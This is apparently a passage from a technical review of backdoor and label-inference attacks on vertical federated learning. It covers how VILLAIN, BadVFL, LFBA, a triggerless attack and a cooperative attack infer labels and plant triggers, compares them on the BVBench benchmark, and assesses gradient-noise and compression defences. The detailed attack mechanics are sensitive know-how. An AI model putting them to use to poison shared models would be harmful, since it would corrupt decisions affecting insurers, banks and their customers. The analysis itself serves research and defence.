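The papers on the two BadVFL attacks support these placements, but descriptions of some of the other attacks differ. In VILLAIN, the attack by Bai and colleagues, the attacker sends a known record's embedding in place of an unknown record's. Zhao and colleagues say that this needs one known record, whereas Liu, Lou and colleagues say in their 2024 survey that it needs a few. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, describe BackSplitVFL as inferring labels from the signs of gradients, which works when the attacker outputs one number per class. Zhao and colleagues list no inference step for BackSplitVFL.

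The order is only rough. An attacker with records of every class also has a record of the target class, which makes that step stronger than the ones before it. Output probabilities are a different kind of knowledge, because an attacker who sees them can label any record as the joint model would, without any labelled examples. As with direct inference, the attacker must still learn which position in the list means "low risk". One of the two HijackVFL versions that use probabilities also assumes labels for the target class.

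Zhao and colleagues also count both knowing the number of classes and having examples of every class as knowledge of the "full label space". These assumptions are very different, since the wearable company could learn from a contract that the insurer uses three risk classes and still not know any customer's class.

One record of the target class can be much easier to get than records of every class, because the attacker's target is often the common class. A retailer that wants a bank's model to approve a bad borrower needs only one customer who repaid a loan, and most borrowers repay. To collect examples of both classes, it would also have to find people who defaulted. But Zhao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has even one target-class example.

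### Starting from one record

In the attack by Xuan and colleagues, the attacker takes part normally until it has received the gradient for its one known record. It then chooses five unknown records in each batch and sends the known record's embedding in place of theirs. The other party still sends the correct embeddings. The attacker computes the cosine similarity between each returned gradient and the known record's gradient. If the similarity is above 0.6, it infers that the unknown record is in the target class.

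Xuan and colleagues' attacker sends false embeddings, as VILLAIN's does, so it is not honest-but-curious, although they say it strictly follows the protocol.

To explain why the comparison works, they consider a one-layer top model and give the gradient as the row of weights for the true class. This leaves out the model's prediction $p$, which is part of the full gradient, $W^{\top}(p-y)$, and affects how well the method works at different stages of training.

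In an example with three classes, we can compare records by the error $p-y$ alone. At the start of training, the model gives each class a probability of about 0.33. Every record of the first class then has the error $(-0.67, 0.33, 0.33)$, so any two of them have a cosine similarity of 1. A record of the second class has the error $(0.33, -0.67, 0.33)$, and its similarity to a record of the first class is $-0.5$, so the classes are very easy to tell apart.

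Later, the predictions for two records of the same class may differ. If the errors are $(-0.1, 0.09, 0.01)$ and $(-0.1, 0.01, 0.09)$, their similarity is 0.65, just above the threshold of 0.6. Errors from different classes can never have a similarity above 0.5, however many classes there are, so no record of the wrong class would pass if the gradients preserved the angles between the errors. Real weights distort these angles, so mistakes are possible.

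VILLAIN compares the sizes of the gradients, which become informative later in training. At the start of training, the error has a length of 0.82 whichever of the three classes is correct. Once the model has learnt to rely on the attacker's embedding, a known record of the first class might produce the prediction $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$. The error then has a length of about 0.12 if the unknown record is also in the first class, and about 1.31 if it is in the second.

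This would explain two observations that seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients separate into classes only early in training, while Lee and colleagues say that VILLAIN cannot start until the models are well trained. How gradients cluster depends partly on their direction, whereas VILLAIN uses only their size.

Gradient replacement avoids the search because the attacker does not need to learn any other record's label. As Xuan and colleagues describe it, the attacker updates its bottom model on triggered records using the gradient of its known target-class record instead of the triggered records' own gradients. The result depends heavily on which target-class record the attacker knows.

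Xuan and colleagues tested both methods with two parties:

| Dataset | Joint model without attack | Joint model with BadVFL | BadVFL, attack success | Gradient replacement, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 80.7% | 95.0% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 79.6% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 19.2% |
| Breast tissue images | 91.9% | 89.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.6% | 85.0% | 99.0% | 52.0% |

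Finding more target-class records seems to help a great deal on three of the datasets. But the comparison doesn't isolate that step, because BadVFL also modifies the selected records so that the model relies more on the trigger. For the label inference itself, Xuan and colleagues show how many of the selected records came from each class and report that most selections were correct.

They also say that the choice of known record makes little difference to their attack, but Lee and colleagues found otherwise. When Lee and colleagues ran the attack with ten participants, five of them attackers, its success rate on MNIST averaged 36.5% with a spread of 35.9 points. They attribute the failed runs to unsuitable starting records. This was not a direct replication, because they had to adapt a single-attacker method to a group. Still, an attacker with only one known record has no others to compare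 it with, and an unusual record could lead the attacker to the wrong class.

### Starting from records of every class

The attacker in the other BadVFL, by Naseri and colleagues, has to find two classes, the target class and a source class whose records it wants the model to misclassify. It has an auxiliary labelled set from outside the training data, with the same classes and feature distribution. It runs these records through its bottom model, trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings, and uses the classifier to label the training records. This is close to model completion, and here too the auxiliary set may include unlabelled records.

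Lee and colleagues describe this classifier as inferring labels from the server's gradients, which is slightly misleading. The classifier takes embeddings as input, and these come from a bottom model that the attacker trained using the gradients.

With two parties on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 85% of the time for randomly chosen source and target classes, and main task accuracy fell by 4%. With the best choice of classes, the attack succeeded 89% of the time and accuracy fell by 5%.

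The main problem with using model completion for a backdoor is that it needs a trained bottom model, but the attacker has to plant the backdoor during joint training. Xuan and colleagues reject it for this reason and because it needs "many auxiliary labeled data". The second objection is less convincing, since model completion worked fairly well on CIFAR-10 with only ten known labels.

An attacker could instead complete its model partway through training, as Naseri and colleagues do. They found it difficult to decide when to stop inferring labels and start on the backdoor, because the attacker's embeddings don't separate the classes early in training, and waiting too long leaves little training in which to plant the backdoor. Two later attacks avoid this problem, one by inferring the labels before joint training begins and the other by not interfering with training.

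### What "label-free" still requires

Some of these attacks assume that the attacker has enough labels. Zhao and colleagues put BackSplitVFL and LMP in this group. VILLAIN and both BadVFL attacks instead use a few known labels to infer more. Papers may describe an attack of this second kind as working without labels. Xuan and colleagues claim to inject triggers "without label information", and Naseri and colleagues ask whether an attack is possible without access to the labels. Both mean that the attacker can't see the active party's labels, although it still has labelled records of its own.

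LFBA stands for "label-free backdoor attack". Zhao and colleagues place it among the attacks that need knowledge of the target class, but elsewhere they describe it as not assuming perfectly labelled samples. These descriptions would both be true if the attacker can sort records into classes by their gradients but still needs to know which group is the target class.

To plant a targeted backdoor, the attacker must identify the target class but not the others. Suppose the wearable company sorted the insurer's customers perfectly into three unnamed groups and tied a trigger to one of them. The trigger might produce "low risk", or it might get every applicant rejected. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker without labels could tie a different trigger to each group and observe the effects once the model is in use. The attacker would then need to see the model's decisions instead of a labelled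 example, and those decisions also come from outside the training protocol.

The version of HijackVFL that uses output probabilities instead of labels could also be called label-free, but its attacker sees the joint model's predictions, which may be more useful than a few dozen labels.

### The triggerless attack

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, February 2026) presents an attack that plants nothing in the model. The attacker is honest-but-curious during training and keeps its bottom model's embeddings from the last round. It also has one labelled record of each class. Liu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because partners usually share a few training examples before they begin.

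The attacker computes the embeddings of its labelled records and uses them as starting points to cluster all the stored embeddings, one cluster per class, which gives it an average embedding for each class. When the active party later asks about a person whose result the attacker wants to change, the attacker sends an embedding derived from the target class's average instead of the person's own.

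Liu and colleagues call this a triggerless backdoor, but it isn't a backdoor under the usual definition, because the joint model is exactly the one that honest training would have produced. The attack is closer to giving false input to a model that works properly, so defences that look for tampering during training won't detect it.

In the main experiments, the attacker was one of four passive parties, or one of three for Criteo. The active party had no features, and the features were divided at random among the passive parties.

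| Dataset | Known labels | Labels inferred correctly | Joint model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 55.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 51.4% | 86.5% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20.7% | 65.2% | 85.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 21.0% | 56.5% | 88.5% |
| Criteo | 2 | 65.5% | 77.6% | 100% |

The label inference is poor. On CIFAR-10, it is about 11 points better than guessing. Liu and Lyu's clustering did far better when the attacker held whole photographs and nearly the whole network.

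The Criteo figure may be worse than the accuracy of always answering "no click". If a quarter of the records were clicks, which would fit the joint model's accuracy, that constant answer would beat the attacker by about 10 points. The 100% attack success is also weak evidence for this method, because three older trigger-based attacks all scored at least 99.9% on the same data.

On the photographs, the attack succeeds far more often than the attacker labels a record correctly. Liu and colleagues explain that success depends much more on how well the embeddings represent the classes than on the accuracy of the inferred labels. This makes sense because the attacker needs only one convincing embedding for the target class. The average embedding of a cluster can lie in that class's region even when many of the cluster's members belong to other classes, particularly if the clustering started from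 a correctly labelled record.

The attacker may not even need to infer any labels. It already has a genuine target-class record and could send an embedding derived from that record alone. Comparing this simpler attack with the published one would show how much the clustering adds. Increasing the seed from one labelled record per class to 450 made only a limited difference to attack success, which is consistent with the clustering adding little.

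Training the bottom model matters much more. In one experiment, the attacker lowered its learning rate to a hundredth of the other parties' rate, so its bottom model barely changed. The attack's success rate fell from 94.0% to 3.0% on MNIST and from 85.1% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10. Presumably, the attacker's embeddings then carried little information about the classes, so the top model relied on them very little.

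Inaccurate labels do matter in the selective version of the attack, in which the attacker changes only records it believes belong to a chosen source class. With 20.7% accuracy, about four in five of the CIFAR-10 records it selects would belong to another class. The published success rate of 84.0% for this version covers only the altered records that truly belong to the source class, so it greatly overstates how well the attack would work for someone who wanted to change predictions for one class and leave the rest alone.

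Liu and colleagues also ran VILLAIN, the BadVFL attack by Naseri and colleagues, and BackSplitVFL in the same setting. None of them succeeded more than 12% of the time on the four image datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to poor label inference, which leads the attackers to put triggers on the wrong records, and partly to the presence of other honest parties. Their results suggest that the other parties are mainly responsible. On Fashion-MNIST, VILLAIN's label inference accuracy was only somewhat lower with four passive parties than in a two-party system (51.5% versus 59.7%), but its attack success fell from 100% to 11.6%.

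More parties weaken the triggerless attack too. With a single passive party, it succeeded every time, as expected, since that party supplies all of the top model's input. The success rate fell to 70.8% with 28 passive parties on MNIST and to 54.3% with 32 on CINIC-10.

### The cooperative attack

In the attack that Lee and colleagues published in January 2025, several attackers instead infer the labels before joint training begins, using no gradients from the server. They share their features with one another, so each sees more of every record than it holds itself. In the standard experiment, five of the ten participants are attackers, all in contact with one another, and together they hold half of the features.

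Each attacker trains a variational autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder compresses a record $x$ into a small bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the record from a point drawn from that distribution. If $\bar x$ is the rebuilt record, the loss is

$$L_{\text{VAE}} = \lambda\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2 + (1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, and keeps the compressed records in a compact region.

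Nothing in this loss requires records of the same class to have similar values of $\mu$. Lee and colleagues therefore add metric learning, which trains a network to place similar records close together. It compares three labelled records at a time. The anchor $a$ and the positive $p$ are both in the target class, and the negative $n$ is in another class. If $d$ is the distance between the $\mu$ values of two records, the added loss is

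$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(d(a,p)^2 - d(a,n)^2 + \kappa,\; 0\big)$$

The margin $\kappa$ is 0.2 for CIFAR-10. If the squared distance from the anchor is 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes the negative away or pulls the positive closer. With the positive still at 0.5, the loss is zero once the squared distance to the negative is at least 0.7. For each anchor, the attacker uses the farthest positive and the nearest negative, because easier examples would contribute very little to training.

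The attacker then trains a classifier on the $\mu$ values of its labelled records and applies it to the rest. The attacker keeps a record only if the classifier gives the target class a probability above a threshold, which is 0.9985 for CIFAR-10 and 0.999 for MNIST. Finally, the attackers vote. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, a record must appear on more than $\lceil A/2\rceil$ of the lists from $A$ attackers, or at least four lists if there are five attackers. This strict selection suits a backdoor because the attackers need only enough target-class records to make up 1% of the training set, or 0.5% for CIFAR-100.

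| Dataset | Classes | Known labels | Of these, in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 360 | about 58 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 360 | about 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 350 | 49 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 560 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped | 20 | 487 | about 75 |

These seeds are less than 1% of each training set, but they are large compared with the other attacks' seeds. The CIFAR-10 seed is almost nine times the 40 labels that Fu and colleagues used and 35 times the seed of the triggerless attack. If the attacks are ordered by what they assume, the cooperative attack probably belongs with those that need records of every class, because the classifier predicts all the classes, even though the triplet loss only has to distinguish the target class from the rest.

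Lee and colleagues show the accuracy of the inferred labels in a chart without stating the values. They report that it was higher than for VILLAIN and the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues on all five datasets. Their comments on CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. They cite it as a dataset where the attack succeeds although the inferred labels are not very accurate, and a few sentences later as an example of high accuracy.

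The missing values would also help show how much a competent attacker can learn without joint training, because these attackers infer the labels before that training begins.

The backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time on MNIST, 88.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10. VILLAIN reached between 41.6% and 67.1% on these datasets, although Lee and colleagues had to extend it from one attacker to five. They attribute their backdoor's advantage partly to better labels and partly to a stronger trigger. Adding metric learning raised success from 76.2% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, but by only 5 points on MNIST and 3 on Fashion-MNIST. This is indirect evidence that separating the classes better helps more when the images are complex.

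The vote seems to matter even more. In a variant where each attacker adds its own small trigger, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.8% to 34.5% when each attacker relied on its own list instead of the vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the attackers then chose different records, so many records carried only part of the trigger. The vote therefore coordinates the attackers as well as correcting their labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

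Such cooperation is plausible in the setting Lee and colleagues consider, where an intruder takes over several drones or sensors in one network. It is much less plausible for the insurer's partners, because the wearable company and the clinic would have to exchange records that privacy law stops them from pooling. The attackers also need to be well connected to one another. In a larger experiment with ten attackers, those with few links saw so little of each record that the vote selected no MNIST or SVHN records in which to plant the backdoor.

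## How accurate the inferred labels must be, and whether the assumption is realistic

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that if label inference works less well than people believe, targeted backdoors are also less of a threat, because the attacker must find target-class records before planting a backdoor. This is only partly right, since the attacker needs only a few hundred records and can skip any whose label it is unsure about.

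### A fairly clean set from a mediocre model

Take an invented attacker with 50,000 training records in ten equally common classes. Its inference model labels only half of them correctly. It puts 5,000 records in the target class, and 2,500 of those belong there. The attacker then keeps only the guesses about which its model is most confident:

| Minimum confidence | Records kept | Truly in the target class | Share of kept records that are right | Share of the class found |
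|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 90% | 11% |

At the highest threshold, the inferred labels are correct for 90% of the chosen records, although the model is still only 50% accurate. The 600 records are also enough for an attack that poisons 1% of the training set.

Without this selection, the advantage disappears. A model's overall accuracy is the average of how often each label it assigns is correct, weighted by how often it assigns that label. If an attacker picks at random from its model's guesses for a target class, the share of correct labels in the resulting set will therefore equal the model's accuracy, on average across target classes.

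Liu and colleagues' experiments for their triggerless attack show the gap in practice. On MNIST, VILLAIN inferred 55% of labels correctly. The joint model classified 75% of the training records that VILLAIN had triggered as the target class. Among the triggered records that truly belonged to that class, the figure was 99.5%. If the model classified the triggered records from other classes by their true labels, about 76% of the records VILLAIN chose did belong to the target class.

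Being more selective weakens the backdoor because fewer records are poisoned. When Naseri and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 records they had placed in the target class, the attack succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 61% when they poisoned 1%. Selection also works only if confident guesses are more often right, and a classifier trained on a few dozen examples can be confident and wrong. The cooperative attack by Lee and colleagues uses thresholds of up to 0.99999 on the grouped CIFAR-100 classes, which suggests that 0.95 would have been far too low there.

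Waiting too long for better labels also weakens the attack. Naseri and colleagues trained for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 and varied when the attacker switched from inferring labels to poisoning. The attack's success rate was 35% when it switched after 10 rounds, 85% after 60 and 37% after 90. They set the switch to happen when the joint model reached about 70% of its final test accuracy, but a passive party normally cannot see that accuracy.

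### Why the last few errors matter

The trigger has to outweigh the other parties' embeddings, which the top model also receives and which point to the true class. If the trigger were the top model's only input, a set with 50% correct labels would be more than enough, because the target class would still be the most likely one.

A rough calculation shows how clean the set must be for that. Let $p$ be the share of triggered training records that belong to the target class $t$. Assume that the mistakes are spread evenly over the other $C-1$ classes, that all classes are equally common, and that the trigger reveals nothing about a record except its class. By Bayes' rule, seeing the trigger then multiplies the odds of $t$ against any other class $c$ by

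$$R = \frac{P(\text{trigger}\mid t)}{P(\text{trigger}\mid c)} = \frac{(C-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

With ten classes, $R$ is 9 when half the records are right, 36 at 80%, 81 at 90% and 891 at 99%. Suppose that without the trigger the model would give a record's true class a probability of 0.95 and the target class 0.005, making the true class 190 times as likely as the target. A trigger learnt from the 99% set would reverse the prediction, but one learnt from the 90% set would not. If the model were less sure and gave the two classes 0.6 and 0.05, the 80% set would be enough to reverse it.

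Real networks won't follow this formula closely, and an attacker can make its trigger stronger than an ordinary embedding. Wrongly labelled records also tend to come from similar classes. If 90% of the records labelled "dog" are correct and the rest are all cats, $R$ against cats is only 9. Still, the calculation suggests that no single accuracy is required for a backdoor, because the label error it can tolerate depends on how clearly the other parties' features identify the true class.

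### BVBench

Published success rates are hard to compare because each group tests its attack with its own networks, training settings and datasets. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, BVBench, to remove these differences. It runs nine attacks for 50 epochs with the same optimiser, learning rate and two-layer top model, and the bottom model varies only with the type of data.

Five of the datasets have features that divide naturally between parties. Satellite has images from 16 parties, KUHAR and Vehicle have tables from two, NUSWIDE has tables from five, and PTB-XL has mixed data from three. CIFAR-10, whose photographs are cut in half, is included for comparison with earlier work.

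The table gives attack success in percent. PMP comes from the same paper as LMP, and BAEVFL is an attack designed for training under encryption. The first row is explained below.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with no effect | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| BackSplitVFL | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
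| LMP | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| PMP | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| LFBA | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| HijackVFL | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| BAEVFL | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| VILLAIN | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |

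BackSplitVFL or LMP scores highest on every dataset. Both start with several known target-class records and infer no others. This is consistent with wrong labels weakening the other attacks, but it doesn't prove it, because BackSplitVFL and LMP also put their triggers directly into the embedding, which Zhao and colleagues found more effective than changing the features. PMP has the same two advantages and does much worse than BackSplitVFL on four of the six datasets.

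Some attacks also damaged the joint model badly enough for the active party to notice. In BVBench, VILLAIN reduced main task accuracy on the KUHAR dataset from 62.9% to 12.4%, measured as the F1 score averaged over classes.

Zhao and colleagues took each attack's settings from its original paper or tuned them on CIFAR-10, then used them on every dataset. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate what a careful attacker could do. VILLAIN scored 10% on CIFAR-10, which means it had no measurable effect, whereas Lee and colleagues got 67% from a version they had adapted themselves. Differences in settings probably explain some of this gap. But a real attacker gets only one training run and can't tune the attack on that run beforehand.

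### The floor of the success rate

A success rate of 33% sounds like a backdoor that works a third of the time. In BVBench, it can mean that the backdoor doesn't work at all. For target class $t$, Zhao and colleagues define attack success as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} P(\text{prediction} = t \mid \text{true class } c,\ \text{trigger present})$$

The score averages over classes so that the most common class can't dominate it, but the sum includes the target class. If the model is accurate and the trigger does nothing, every target-class record still gets the prediction $t$ and no other record does, which gives a score of $1/C$.

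An inaccurate model doesn't change this floor if the score is also averaged over all $C$ targets. Each record gets one prediction, so that record counts as a success for exactly one target.

On average, BAEVFL did no better than random guessing, with 33.3% on three-class Vehicle and 5.6% on 18-class KUHAR. Naseri and colleagues' attack also did no better than guessing on NUSWIDE, where it scored 49.9% with two classes. On both Satellite and KUHAR, six of the nine attacks scored below chance or less than ten points above it.

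An attack can score very low because its trigger pushes records into the wrong class, even if the trigger isn't too weak. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% from one epoch to the next, then returned to 100% two epochs later. A trigger with no effect would have scored about 33% throughout. At 0%, the model no longer assigned even records from the target class to that class, so the trigger was evidently pushing records into some other class, and the attacker couldn't reliably control which class the model predicted.

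To estimate how often a trigger redirects records from the other classes, we can subtract the floor and rescale:

$$s = \frac{\text{ASR} - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}$$

This adjustment assumes that triggered target-class records stay in the target class and that the model makes few other mistakes. LFBA's 95.1% on Vehicle falls to about 93%, so that attack did work. VILLAIN's 55.3% on NUSWIDE falls to about 11%.

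Lee and colleagues test their trigger only on records outside the target class, so the floor in their experiments is close to zero and their percentages need no such correction. BVBench understates Naseri and colleagues' attack because it averages over all classes, while the attack aims to move records from only one. Moving every record of that source class and no others would score only 20% on CIFAR-10. The attack's 15.5% could therefore mean that it moved about half of the source class, which is poor but not a complete failure.

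### Label quality against attack success

LFBA builds its set of target records from gradients. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, present it as needing no information about the task's labels. Zhao and colleagues used it to test how much label quality matters, replacing its inferred labels with labels whose quality they controlled. (They call it the best-performing attack in the benchmark, which their own results don't bear out.)

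On Vehicle, reducing label quality by 20% cut attack success by more than 25%. If these are percentage points, a fall of 25 points means that the trigger redirects about 37 fewer of every 100 records from the other classes, because scores on Vehicle can only range over the 67 points above the floor.

On Satellite, LFBA failed completely even with the true labels, so more accurate label inference would not have helped. The attacker there is one of 16 parties and supplies about 6% of the top model's input. LFBA also puts its trigger in the features, and the bottom model may weaken the trigger before it reaches the active party. Shen and colleagues observe that a joint model tends to ignore a trigger when it can learn from the original features, and they designed part of LFBA to counter this.

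Lee and colleagues are less strict about wrong labels, concluding from their results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN that some error is acceptable as long as target-class records greatly outnumber all the others in the chosen set.

The two findings are closer than they seem. A set that is 80% correct meets Lee and colleagues' condition, and LFBA still worked on Vehicle with somewhat less accurate labels, though less well. Lee and colleagues' joint model classified only 58% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and a model that is often unsure is easier to override. Their attackers also controlled half the features and used a very prominent trigger.

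Lee and colleagues' own results confirm that a backdoor's success depends on more than accurate labels. Their attackers replace the original features of the chosen records with artificial ones before adding the trigger, so that the model has less to learn from besides the trigger. Without this replacement, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 98% to 12%, although the method for inferring labels was the same. Similarly, on MNIST, VILLAIN chose about three quarters of its records correctly, yet its backdoor worked only 2% of the time with three honest parties in the system.

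An experiment by Naseri and colleagues seems to show that the accuracy of the inferred labels hardly affects the attack's success. When they reduced the overlap between the attacker's auxiliary set and the training data from 70% to 40%, label accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55% to 34%, but attack success fell only from 85% to 84%. On CIFAR-100, label accuracy fell from 41% to 32%, and attack success fell from 77% to 75%.

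One explanation is that the attack works even when many records in the poisoned set are mislabelled. Another is that label inference stayed accurate for the target class but got worse for the others. If "overlap" means the share of classes for which the attacker has examples, an attacker with examples of four classes out of ten can't label more than 40% of the records correctly, however well it recognises the target. The overall accuracies can't distinguish between these explanations, but the share of correctly labelled records in the poisoned set would.

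The same distinction may explain a surprising result in BVBench. Zhao and colleagues say that LFBA's label inference fails on PTB-XL, yet the attack scored 78% there, far above the floor of 20%. They measure label inference by the F1 score averaged over all classes, so confusion among the other four classes can lower the score even if the attacker has found a clean group of target records.

### An attacker that doesn't know the task

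All these experiments give the attacker some knowledge of the labels, or at least of the target class. Zhao and colleagues think this is the real weakness of the research. The insurer has no obligation to tell the wearable company what the model predicts, so a realistic attack should work without knowing the task, the number of classes, their meanings, or any labels. They conclude that no existing attack is feasible under these conditions.

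*A Practical Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information* had made a milder version of the complaint, that label inference requires substantial information attackers seldom have. But according to Liu and colleagues, the attack it proposes still trains its trigger on a small set of labelled records.

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion follows from their definition. They list the knowledge each attack needs, rule out that kind of knowledge, and find that no attack remains. The benchmark results don't show whether real passive parties lack this knowledge. The classification of LFBA is also open to dispute, because Shen and colleagues say it needs no such knowledge.

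To meet the strict definition, an attacker would have to give each unnamed group of records its own trigger, as described earlier. Current attacks are badly suited to this. When Zhao and colleagues made them target every class of Satellite at once, BackSplitVFL succeeded every time for the most common class and never for the others. The attacker would also have to guess how many groups to make.

### What passive parties know in practice

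Whether the strict definition is realistic depends on what partners tell one another, and the papers on both sides mostly assert an answer without evidence. Liu and colleagues claim that partners usually share a few training examples, but cite no source. Zhao and colleagues rely on the active party's freedom to stay silent, which doesn't show that active parties usually do.

The setup Zhao and colleagues describe could reveal the number of classes to the partners. The parties first negotiate payment and agree on design choices such as model architectures. Every partner can count the classes if the agreed design includes the last layer of the top model, but not if each partner learns only the size of its own embedding.

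Their example of an attack is also hard to reconcile with total ignorance of the task. In it, a wearable company gets the insurer to approve an ineligible applicant, so the company must already know that the model decides insurance applications. In general, an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to know what the possible answers are. A party that knew nothing about the task might still sabotage it, but it would have no reason to prefer one target class over another until it had seen the model in use.

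Data-protection law gives some reason to think that partners know the general purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and to tell people what those purposes are. If the wearable company processes the data on the insurer's behalf, their contract must state the nature and purpose of the processing. The company would struggle to meet these duties if it knew only that it was sending lists of numbers to someone. However, these duties show only what a law-abiding partner ought to know, and a purpose as broad as "assessing insurance risk" does not reveal whether there are two risk classes or ten.

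WeBank's risk models, mentioned earlier, support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues say the models are for loans to small businesses, and an agency that supplies invoice data for them would almost certainly know this. But it may not know whether the label is a missed payment, a default or the bank's own rating, and it need not know the outcome of any loan.

So the most plausible passive party seems to be one that knows the subject of the model but not its exact labels. That is more knowledge than Zhao and colleagues allow, but less than most attacks assume.

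### What a labelled set presupposes

To build an auxiliary labelled set, the attacker must already know what the labels represent. For example, a retailer must know that the bank's label is default before it can record that a customer defaulted. Model completion requires examples of every class, so the attacker must also know the list of classes. The small size of the set obscures how much the attacker is assumed to know, since even one labelled record per class reveals the number of classes.

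Labelled examples that the active party shares are an exception, because their labels could be codes that don't reveal what the classes mean. An attacker with four records marked "class 2" could complete its model and plant a backdoor for class 2 without knowing what class 2 was. It would then need to find out whether the backdoor got people approved or rejected.

A partner that knows only the label's subject might guess its definition almost correctly. Suppose the retailer asks its staff whether they have ever defaulted, while the bank's label is a payment more than 90 days late in the loan's first year. Most answers would match the bank's labels, but someone who defaulted in the third year would enter the auxiliary set with the wrong label. The retailer couldn't remove this error by keeping only its model's most confident predictions, because the model would have learnt the wrong definition.

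## Defences against label inference

A defence can remove only what joint training adds to the attack. Even if the wearable company's bottom model carried no information about the insurer's labels, the company could still train a classifier on its activity data and a few dozen labelled customers alone, and use it to predict the remaining labels.

This affects how to score a defence. Write $a_{\text{def}}$ for the attacker's accuracy with the bottom model it gets under the defence, and $a_{\text{alone}}$ for its accuracy with only its own features and known labels. A sensible attacker uses whichever is better:

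$$a = \max(a_{\text{def}},\, a_{\text{alone}})$$

Pushing $a_{\text{def}}$ below $a_{\text{alone}}$ gains nothing, because the attacker will just discard the bottom model.

A defence can lower accuracy on the main task, but the defended joint model must still be better than one the insurer could train on its own features without sharing anything. Otherwise, the insurer has no reason to invite partners. Papers on defences usually compare the defended model only with the undefended one.

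### Changing the gradients

The gradient is the only thing the active party sends back during training, so it is the obvious thing to alter. Fu and colleagues tested four ways of doing so:

- Noise: the active party adds small random numbers to the gradient.
- Compression: it sends only the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.
- Privacy-preserving deep learning: it picks entries at random, adds noise to each, and keeps those that still exceed a threshold, until it has a set share of the entries.
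- Discretised gradients: it measures the spread of the gradient values in the first epoch, discards later values more than two standard deviations from the mean, and rounds the rest to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values.

The table shows how the defences performed on CIFAR-10 against the direct inference attack, which infers labels from gradient signs when there is no top model. Without a defence, the attack's accuracy is 100%.

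| Defence | Setting | Joint model | Direct inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | scale 0.001 | 83.2% | 49.1% |
| Noise | scale 0.01 | 71.9% | 24.5% |
| Compression | half the entries kept | 82.6% | 99.3% |
| Compression | a quarter kept | 80.5% | 92.5% |
| Privacy-preserving deep learning | half kept | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| Privacy-preserving deep learning | a quarter kept | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| Discretised gradients | 24 intervals | 81.5% | 97.6% |
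| Discretised gradients | 6 intervals | 65.8% | 90.9% |

Noise works because it flips the signs of gradient entries, whereas discretising hardly changes them. Compression fails because it keeps the largest entries, including the one that reveals the label. The entry for the true class is $p_c - 1$ and the others sum to $1 - p_c$, so the true-class entry is as large in magnitude as all the others combined.

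Privacy-preserving deep learning gives the best result, reducing attack accuracy to 38.9%, still almost four times the chance level, with joint-model accuracy at 82.2%. An attacker could also average each record's gradients over many epochs to partly cancel out independent noise. Even partly correct labels can serve as an auxiliary set for model completion.

Model completion is much harder to stop this way. The attacker doesn't need to read any single gradient, because its bottom model has combined thousands of them during training. Noise that averages out for the joint model also averages out for the attacker. Fu and colleagues tested the active variant, in which the attacker speeds up its own training. On CIFAR-10, lowering the attack's accuracy to about 25% also lowered the joint model's accuracy from 81.4% to about 40% with privacy-preserving deep learning, and to about 60% with discretised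 gradients. Even 25% is above the 17% that an attacker with 40 labels and an untrained bottom model reached.

The defences worked no better on the other datasets. On the breast tissue images, heavy compression lowered the F1 scores of both the attacker and the joint model by about 0.30. On Criteo, compression had no clear effect on either. Noise at a scale of 0.001 even strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10, perhaps because slightly disturbed training produced a more robust bottom model.

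Encrypting the gradients has the same limitation. In the encrypted protocol that Liu, Zou and colleagues studied, each passive party still gets an unencrypted trained bottom model, which is all that model completion requires.

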